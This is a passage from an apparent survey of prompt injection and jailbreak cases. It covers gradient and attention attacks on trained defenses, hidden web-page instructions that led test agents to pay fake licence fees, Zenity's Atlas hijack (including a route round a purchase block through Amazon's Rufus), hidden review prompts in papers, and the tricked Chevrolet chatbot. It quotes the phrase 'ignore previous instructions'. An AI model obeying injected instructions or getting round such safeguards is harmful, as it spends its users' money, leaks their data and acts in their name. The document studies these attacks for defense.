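The left side is the best an outsider can do, and the right side is the best a fully informed attacker can do. A defense that keeps the right side low is therefore safe against both.

This guarantee holds only if the test uses the best possible attack, and no one knows what that is. Pandya's group studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. Handwritten injections almost never worked against either. A standard automated attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose extra tokens, succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

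The group then designed an attack that chooses tokens to draw the model's attention toward the injected instruction. Attention is an internal measure of how much each token influences the others. The attack succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on Mistral and 57% of the time on Llama-3, both open models. SecAlign's earlier near-perfect score also came from a white-box test, but with a weaker attack.

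The new attack could also add slightly more text, 25 tokens instead of the 20 allowed in the original tests. Pandya and colleagues consider this fair because an email has no natural length limit, whereas in the small-perturbation game a large change would make the image look different.

These percentages don't predict how often an attack email to a Copilot user would succeed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ ways to fill 25 places, and the attacker needs gradients to search them efficiently. Computing those gradients requires the weights of the model behind Copilot, which Microsoft's customers don't get. But the EchoLeak researchers didn't need the weights, so keeping a defense's weights secret isn't enough to make it safe.

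Whether it is fair to assume the attacker has full knowledge depends on the part of the system. If the application runs on an open model, it is fair to assume the attacker knows the weights, because they can download the same model. For any product on general sale, it is at least partly fair to assume the attacker knows the filters and how the application assembles its text, because they can buy a copy and experiment with it.

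The assumption that the attacker knows the user's exact question is the hardest to justify, because the attacker cannot learn from open weights or a practice copy what a particular employee will ask. It is more plausible when no person asks a question and the application instead gives its model the same instruction for every incoming email, such as to summarize it or sort it into a folder. The application then handles the attacker's email in nearly the same way as the attacker's practice copy did.

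## Web pages that give orders to browsing agents

The sender of an email like the one used in EchoLeak can choose whom to attack. An attacker who plants instructions on a public web page has to wait for an agent to visit, and doesn't know whose agent it will be, which model it uses or what its user has asked for. But the attacker can use a single page to attack every agent that reads it.

### Two criminal campaigns

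Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns the company found on the open web. Zscaler sells security products, and its report ends by noting that its platform detects these threats.

In the first campaign, the attacker made a website that looked like the documentation of a Python library and filled it with search terms so that it would rank high when a programmer's agent looked for the library. The attacker claimed, in text and metadata that a human visitor wouldn't see, that the agent had to buy a $3 developer license to fix an error. The agent could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency payment the site displayed a fake license key. The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to sites of this kind. Judging by their names, the other repositories offered tools for tasks such as restaurant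 bookings and visa applications.

The site offered human visitors the same license, so a careless programmer could lose $3 without using an agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks. The report therefore doesn't show that any agent paid for the license outside a test.

Zscaler ran that test itself, using an agent it built that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. It tried the agent with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four of the models paid: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models tested, not a 15% chance that any given agent will pay. Even with one of those four models, an agent might not have paid if it had a spending limit or had to ask its user first.

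The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first in answers to questions such as how to log in. The attacker presumably wanted agents to send their users there. If so, the attack still had to fool the user afterwards, as phishing does, but the user would arrive on their own assistant's recommendation.

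For this campaign, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the agent which web addresses it could trust for DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the genuine one was among the pages provided. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was given only the fake. The phishing detector Draganovic's group studied also relies on comparing pages with those of the real brand. Zscaler's test may understate the danger, though, because asking which sites to trust already prompts the model to look for fakes. An agent asked only to check a balance might be less careful.

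### The Atlas demonstration

In August 2026, researchers from the security firm Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how a web page could take over Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. According to Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas*, the attack began with a comment under a post on X. When the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led the agent to a page they had prepared. Instructions hidden on that page made the agent open WhatsApp in the browser, where the user was logged in, and send every contact an invitation to sign up for the same newsletter. The attack could then spread through any contact who also used such an agent.

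Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading or controlling another site the user has open. An agent isn't confined this way, because its job is to work across sites with the user's logins. The outsider uses the agent's permissions, as in EchoLeak, but here they cover every account the user is logged in to.

Atlas had filters for suspicious pages and actions, and it had instructions to ask before sending a message. Zenity got past all these defenses, mainly by making the attacker's steps look like part of the user's task. Zenity still considered Atlas the best protected of the browsers it had tested. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the wider study found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

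In a second attack, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not press the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to make it do so and concluded that the limit was written into the browser's code and didn't depend on the model's judgment. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it. Rufus had received an ordinary request from the customer's account, with no injected instructions and no sign that a hijacked agent had written it.

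Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February and wrote of "meaningful risks" from prompt injection in agents. It later said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to the browsing features of its newer ChatGPT app. Zenity maintains that no patch can exist, because such a browser is meant to read pages and act on them. OpenAI had already conceded in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. It had separately announced that it would shut Atlas down on 9 August.

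Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes a demonstration by the security firm LayerX in which six browser agents copied a user's login credentials and sent them to an attacker. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to but failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. A University of Washington team, which has no security product to sell, made one website steal information from another through Atlas. The team found that browsers were generally safer when they gave their agents fewer permissions.

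In all these demonstrations, the researchers played both the attacker and the user. In the campaigns Zscaler found, criminals wrote the pages, but the only agents known to have obeyed them were Zscaler's. Criminals have used injection against real victims. GTG-50020, for example, used it to take keys from an AI vendor's testing system, but that attack didn't rely on a public web page.

### How many pages contain injections

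Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were false alarms, for example tutorials about prompt injection. After removing these, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

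They added another 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted the whole collection by purpose. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Keeping AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
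| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a page, product or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

About 81% of the injections in Common Crawl came from the websites' own operators, and the main targets were programs that collect web content in bulk. By the four questions, such an operator is an outsider attacking a system that works for somebody else. But an operator who wants to stop a company from copying a site probably sees the company's agent as the intruder, and the four questions don't determine who is in the right.

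Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the collection. Criminals may be more common than that, because the search could find only familiar English phrases on publicly accessible pages. It would miss disguised instructions, instructions in other languages, and pages that show the injection only to certain agents. It might also have missed Zscaler's fake documentation, since a false error message with a request for $3 may not contain any of those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

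Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, which makes it hard to tell how large the increase was in absolute terms. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. The scan left out social media, where Zenity planted its comment.

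Some injections are pranks, but others attempt real fraud. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarizes ten injections that researchers at X-Labs verified on live websites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal API keys. Several sites shared the same templates, which suggests that some attackers copy each other or use common tools.

Most of the injections that Khodayari's group collected would have achieved little. The researchers had 13 models summarize 100 of the pages in four different formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. In six trials, the model detected the injection but still followed it. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models were given a page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

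### How often a determined attacker succeeds

A prankster's first attempt shows little about what a skilled attacker could do. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply.

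The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks were adaptive, since participants could read an agent's response, revise their text and try again as often as they liked. The agents ran in simulated applications, so the results don't reflect every filter that a company might add to a finished product.

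The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to target. Someone writing a web page has neither advantage. But the rates are also too low to describe a real attack, because they count every failed draft, while an attacker would publish only a text that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An agent that resists 99.5% of attempts may therefore still be quite likely to obey the one text an attacker publishes.

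Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table shows results for three of Anthropic's models. The browser figures come from Anthropic, and the rest come from reports by the technology site VentureBeat on the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Setting | What the figure measures | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
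|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of attacks that succeed, at 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Success in 200 attempts | 0% | |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Success on one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

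The tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 used adaptive attackers. The 8.0% and the 78.6% measure different things, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times as vulnerable as its predecessor. The two coding results also don't prove that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6, because the later test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and its attack may have been better.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only up to a point. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

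In July 2026, Anthropic reported a much better result for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt and says the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A ready-made set of attacks is easier to resist than an attacker who studies the new model, so this result is weaker evidence than an adaptive test would give.

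An earlier outside benchmark by Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 alongside models from OpenAI and Google, allowing up to 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on the first attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, while rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as much as 92%. Newer models from the same company can be much harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition and tried them on other models, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

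### Why small success rates can pay

Someone who attacks one company by email needs that company's assistant to fail. The author of a web page only needs some of the visiting agents to fail, and doesn't care which. Expected income is

income = visits × share of agents able to pay × success rate × payment

Suppose 10,000 agents visit the fake documentation page, and 1% of them can spend money without asking anyone. If those 100 agents are split evenly among Zscaler's 26 models, and the same four models pay, about 15 agents will pay $3 each, and the attacker will earn about $46. These figures are assumptions, except for the $3 price and Zscaler's four out of 26. The 2008 spam campaign would have earned the spammer about four cents per 10,000 messages, assuming $100 orders and a 50% commission. But attracting visitors is harder than sending messages, which is why the attacker put so much work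 into search rankings.

A higher price would earn the attackers more from each success but might cause more attempts to fail. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept their prices between $1 and $5 to avoid triggering fraud alerts, making users suspicious or exceeding an agent's spending limit.

Once the page is up, each further visit takes the attacker almost no effort, and the page can stay in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for year-old copies of the pages in their study, and 66% of the copies available already contained an injection. A spammer, by contrast, has to send every message and keep rewording them as filters adapt.

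Not knowing the user's task hinders an attacker less than one might expect. Hofer and colleagues found that injections meant to work across many tasks did at least as well as injections written for one known task. In the competition, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Not knowing the model matters more. Hofer's group found that injections developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, while a method that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time. Similarly, in the competition, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model.

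An attacker can therefore work hard on a text that gets past the best-defended model and probably many others, or write a simple one that works only on weaker models. With payments of $3, the simple text is probably more profitable, and it can earn money even if it never works on the newest models. The people most at risk from such a page are those whose agents run on older or cheaper models and can spend money unsupervised.

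## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers and tricks on company chatbots

Some researchers also hide instructions to AI systems in their own papers, because they suspect a chatbot will write the review and they want a good one. In peer review, a conference or journal sends a submitted paper to other researchers, who recommend whether to publish it. Some of these reviewers upload the paper to a chatbot and have it write the review, often against the rules.

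### Requests for praise in research preprints

In mid-2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden messages in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. The authors wrote one to three sentences telling AI tools to give only a positive review or to praise particular qualities. They hid the text from human readers by making it white or extremely small.

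Ten days later, the journal Nature reported 18 such preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Their authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's count of institutions is much higher than Nikkei's, probably because it included all the authors rather than only the lead authors. Neither count shows how common the practice was among papers under review, since many authors don't post their submissions publicly.

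The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML* traces the idea to a Twitter post from November 2024 and a paper from that December, both intended to expose the weakness, not to exploit it. One of the preprints with hidden text dates from the same December. Job applicants had already hidden instructions in résumés to trick the AI systems that sort them, and Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls hiding them in papers an obvious extension of this.

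A Waseda professor who coauthored one of the papers defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. But a request for praise is a poor way to catch such reviewers, because it leaves no distinctive mark in the review, and an author who receives a suspiciously positive review has an incentive not to report it. A coauthor at KAIST called the insertion inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

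*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of hidden text that would fit the professor's defense better. One tries to make the chatbot refuse to write a review, and the other tries to make it include something that reveals its involvement. Both use the same technique as a hidden request for praise, but neither improves the paper's chances of acceptance.

ICML made a similar distinction in July 2025. Its *Publication Ethics* classes hidden text as scientific misconduct if the author wants a favorable review from a language model, but accepts hidden text that detects whether reviewers are using one. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models for their reviews. It rejected the argument that this ban excuses the author, since an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

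ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its oversight committee and board but did not revoke the papers' acceptance, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected without review because it contained a hidden prompt. The conference's rules hadn't explicitly banned such text. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, classed hidden prompts as research misconduct for 2026, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026).

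### How far hidden text moves a score

The messages found in 2025 may not have worked. Collu's group put five of them into two papers that ICLR had rejected, asked GPT-4o for reviews, and found no measurable effect on the scores. In a preliminary test, the model had already given the unaltered papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 out of 10, which left little room for improvement. Stronger messages written by the researchers did raise scores. The researchers suggest that the original messages failed partly because they conflicted with the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer's request also mattered in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025), where hidden text made no difference when Lin explicitly asked for critical comments.

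Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found a much larger effect. He had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with and without a short added text that praised the paper and requested high scores. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% of the papers without the text and 100% with it. The share rose from 94% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human reviewers gave favorable scores 43% of the time. When Keuper added a text that condemned the paper, both models recommended accepting none.

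Three of the ten models barely reacted to either text. They also often gave scores that don't exist on ICLR's scale, so they may have resisted the hidden instructions only because they were bad at following instructions in general.

Two other studies found GPT-5-mini much harder to influence. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that a general request for a positive review raised the model's ratings only modestly, although more specific instructions had a substantial effect. They had given the model an example paper for each possible score, which may have made its ratings steadier. In Li's study, hidden text raised 10% to 20% of the model's lower scores, depending on the conference. Keuper's 100% therefore depended on his wording and setup as well as the model.

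Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They altered a font so that a person saw a harmless notice where the software read an instruction to write a positive review. They then looked at the papers that each model had scored below 8, roughly the level for acceptance, without the instruction. The table shows results for four of the models on ICLR 2025 papers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

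| Model | Papers scored below 8 without hidden text | Share of those that reached 8 with it | Share of all papers that reached 8 because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash was by far the easiest of the four to influence, but most authors would have gained nothing from hidden text, because the model gave almost 87% of the papers at least an 8 without it. ICLR had rejected about a quarter of the sample. Hidden text would have helped almost nobody with GPT-5.4, which rarely followed it. An author gains most from a model that is fairly strict and easy to influence, such as GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the 12 models.

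Hidden text also has to reach the model to work. In Keuper's tests, ChatGPT read white text in an uploaded file, but Google's Gemini website didn't, apparently because it processed the pages as images.

### An injection with an evader's goal

A hidden request for praise in a paper uses prompt injection, with the author as the outsider. But the author has the same goal as a spammer, which is to get a favorable decision from a system that screens material for somebody else. The attack can't make the chatbot open files or spend money, so the author can gain at most an undeserved good review. It harms the conference and the researchers whose papers lose a place to a weaker one.

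It is less clear whom the system serves. A chatbot that a reviewer uses in secret serves the reviewer, who is supposed to serve the conference. The reviewer has also broken the conference's rules, and so isn't quite the honest user of an ordinary prompt injection. Collu and colleagues call this person "honest-but-lazy", someone who wants to be fair but doesn't want to do the work. The roles are clearer when the conference supplies the model. In its *AI Reviewing Experiment*, for example, the machine learning conference NeurIPS gives some reviewers access to a language model inside its own reviewing system. An author who manipulated that model would be attacking a system that serves the conference, as a spammer attacks a mail provider's filter.

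The survey *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists invisible prompt injection as a form of evasion, alongside tricks like packing a paper with academic jargon. This makes sense for anyone who sorts attacks by goal, but a security engineer who has to remove hidden text from files would probably still call it injection.

Authors can also seek higher scores from AI reviewers without hiding instructions in a paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author has an AI model rewrite the paper once and AI reviewers score it higher. The author doesn't need to know which model the reviewer uses or hide anything from human readers. Most conferences forbid hidden prompts and reject papers that contain them, but laundering breaks none of their current rules, and authors may openly say that they used AI to improve their writing. Like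 the good words a spammer adds to an advertisement, the rewrite changes how the system scores the content without giving it an instruction.

### Conferences that plant their own text

ICML itself hid instructions in the papers submitted to its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives the organizers' account. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

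The organizers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid text in the paper telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing its paper's pair was strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a model. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

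The organizers found that 506 reviewers had broken Policy A in 795 reviews. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML first announced that the papers were connected with all 506 reviewers, and the organizers corrected this on 26 March. They estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

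The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but ICML counted only violations of Policy A, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The check also missed some offenders. In advance tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, 795 detections would correspond to about 990 reviews pasted unchanged from a model's output. That estimate excludes reviewers who reworded the output or removed the hidden text after learning about the method, which was public for almost the whole review period.

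This kind of detection depends on the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. If developers trained models to ignore all instructions in uploaded documents, ICML's method would stop working. A model that resists requests for praise might still add the two phrases, since they don't conflict with the reviewer's request for a critical assessment.

ICML planted its hidden instruction in every submitted paper, including those that Policy B reviewers read. The rules allowed these reviewers to ask a chatbot to explain a paper, but the chatbot would then receive the instruction too. By the four questions, this was a prompt injection against an honest user. The damage was presumably only an odd phrase or two in the answer, and ICML took no action against these reviewers.

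NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the conference, found the text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. The organizers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalize the papers, but Auer thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realizing it.

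The instructions at NeurIPS told models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might well write. Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If every paper contained the same phrases, a match would be much weaker evidence than a match with one of ICML's random pairs. The organizers declined to explain the details because doing so would make the method less effective.

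Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. ICML's case is easier to defend, since it punished only people who had agreed not to use a model. But some coauthors of the 497 papers may have lost a publication without breaking any rule.

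### Customers who turn a company's bot against it

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the deployer's user. An early target was a GPT-3 Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs. The bot replied cheerfully to tweets about remote work. On 15 September 2022, Twitter users found that it would follow new instructions in their tweets. Hundreds of people tried it, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

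In Willison's favorite exchange, a user got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. Others got it to reveal its original instructions, which had little value as a secret because they told it to respond in the "we" form with a positive attitude towards remote work. The Decoder noted that some of the posts broke Twitter's rules and could have gotten the account banned. The damage shown was public embarrassment, since the bot posted its answers under the company's name.

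Users also tricked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, a startup that supplies hundreds of dealerships. GM Authority reported, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that a user named Chris Bakke told it to agree with anything a customer said and to call every offer legally binding. It then agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Other users got cheap offers by posing as the dealership's manager, according to The Decoder. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that others got it to write Python code or recommend a Ford.

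Bakke did not get a car for a dollar. Business Insider, in a report also kept in the AI Incident Database, wrote that the offer wasn't legally binding, but this was a journalist's judgment, not a court's. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* presumed that no dealer had been harmed. The dealer did lose a sales tool when Fullpath shut down the bot on its website, and Fullpath got some bad publicity. Fullpath's chief executive said most people who tried to trick the bot had failed. Users who had the bot write code were using the model at someone else's expense, but nobody estimated the cost. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* couldn't verify the screenshots because the bot was much more restricted when reporters tried it about a day later.

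As in a jailbreak, the attacker was the user. But a $1 offer isn't dangerous information, and a dealer could legitimately tell its chatbot to advertise one. The offer was a problem because a customer had set the price in the dealer's name. The same sentence would have harmed nobody in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because the harm required a company that had let a model speak for it. Schulhoff writes that jailbreaks and prompt injections can generally cause the same harms, such as hate speech or instructions for a bomb. That is true of some harms, but not of this one.

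### What the three labels leave open

The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Case | Who writes the hostile input | Whom the system serves | Who collects the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for praise in a paper | The author | The reviewer, and indirectly the conference | The author | The conference and competing authors |
| Detection text at ICML | The conference | The reviewer | The conference | Reviewers who broke the rules, and their coauthors |
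| remoteli.io bot | Twitter users | The company | The users, mostly as entertainment | The company |
| Chevrolet chatbot | Website visitors | The dealer and its customers | The visitors | The dealer and Fullpath |

All four cases are prompt injection in Willison's broad sense, so the term doesn't distinguish a cheating author from a conference looking for cheats, or either of them from a prankster on Twitter. "Evasion" describes what the cheating author wants but not how the attack works. "Jailbreak" fits the two chatbot cases in that the user is the attacker, but it wrongly implies that the user was trying to get around the developer's safety rules.

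The four questions separate these cases, but the hostile text alone may not be enough to answer them. Auer found this when he blamed the wrong people for the instructions he saw.

The questions also work less well when a system serves two parties. The dealer's chatbot was supposed to help customers, so it had to follow many of their requests, such as comparing two cars, but it shouldn't have let them set the dealer's prices. Whether a customer's instruction is an attack therefore depends on which decisions the dealer has left to customers. Stolen accounts are difficult for a different reason, which is that the criminal in Ryu and colleagues' study gives instructions through the victim's own settings and so looks like the user.

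The questions don't settle who is in the right, just as they don't for website owners who plant text to stop AI companies from copying their pages. ICML and the authors it accused of misconduct both hid instructions to AI models in papers. ICML justified doing so on the grounds that its Policy A reviewers had agreed not to use a model, and that the hidden text served only to check whether they had kept to the agreement.

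## Goals, access and incentives compared

The table compares the main cases by the parties involved, how freely the attacker can write the input, what the attacker learns from each attempt and what consequences they face if it fails.

| Case | Who writes the input | Party served | Party harmed | Constraint on the input | Feedback the attacker sees | Cost of a failed attempt | Source of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
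| Spam and phishing | Spammer or phisher | The recipient | The recipient | People must still understand the offer or believe the page | Sales or stolen passwords, rarely the filter's decision | A tiny fraction of a cent for spam, more for a phishing page | Commissions, stolen accounts |
| Espionage through Claude | The user | The user | The organizations attacked | The request must pass for legitimate work | Every answer | A refusal and some risk of a ban | Secrets |
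| Contest over weapons filters | The participant | The participant | Nobody | The question must pass two filters and still get a detailed answer | Every answer, and a grade in the public round | A few minutes | Prizes, reputation, enjoyment |
| EchoLeak | An outsider | The employee | The employee and employer | Copilot must retrieve the email, and filters must miss it | Only the data that arrives | One email | Confidential files |
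| Fake software documentation | The site's owner | The agent's user | The agent's user | Agents must find the page and follow it | Payments | Almost nothing per visit | $3 payments |
| Request for praise in a paper | The author | The reviewer and the conference | The conference and other authors | People must overlook the text, but the model must read it | The review, much later | Possible rejection for misconduct | A publication |
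| Tricks on company chatbots | A customer | The company and its customers | The company | Almost none | Every reply | A few seconds | Amusement, attention |

Attackers who use the model themselves see every reply, while outsiders see only the output that reaches them. In most of these cases, an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. A researcher who hides text in a conference submission risks more, because a conference that finds it may reject a paper it would otherwise have accepted.

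### What counts as success

A spammer needs the filter to make one wrong decision. The evasion has worked once the message is in the inbox, even if the recipient never buys anything.

A jailbreaker needs content they can use, so it isn't enough that the model stops refusing. If a user types a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the reply contains harmful text, but the user learns nothing from it.

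An outsider who injects instructions needs the agent to take an action or leak information. A tester can check whether this happened, for example whether the agent sent a file.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that harm is much harder to define than misclassification. If an image classifier labels a cat as guacamole, anyone with the correct label can count the error, but there is no such label for a harmful answer. Early jailbreak tests searched the answer for certain strings of text. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the answer, but many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge, for instance, whether instructions for a bomb would work.

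A poor judge can make a defense look better than it is. If a developer filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the filter and the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defense may get a near-perfect score while those answers still reach users.

Rando and colleagues also explain why the jailbreaker's input has no natural bound. In the small-perturbation game, the correct answer depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photo of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier's new answer is correct, so researchers require the altered picture to stay close to the original. In a jailbreak, the developer wants the model to withhold a nerve gas recipe whatever the user types, so there is no original to stay close to. Any input that works counts, including a long conversation, an invented story or a string of gibberish. An attacker who has the model's weights can even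 retrain the model, and the attack still counts if the model gets worse at everything else.

The paper treats the text of a prompt injection as unbounded too. In practice, an outsider has to get the text to the model unnoticed, which limits them more than any rule about wording. A jailbreaker doesn't have this problem, although filters may limit how they word a question.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, because the developer only has to rule out certain outputs. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas "guacamole" is the right label for some pictures and the wrong one for others. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions, as GTG-1002 did with its break-ins. It is hard to write a rule against particular outputs when each one looks acceptable on its own.

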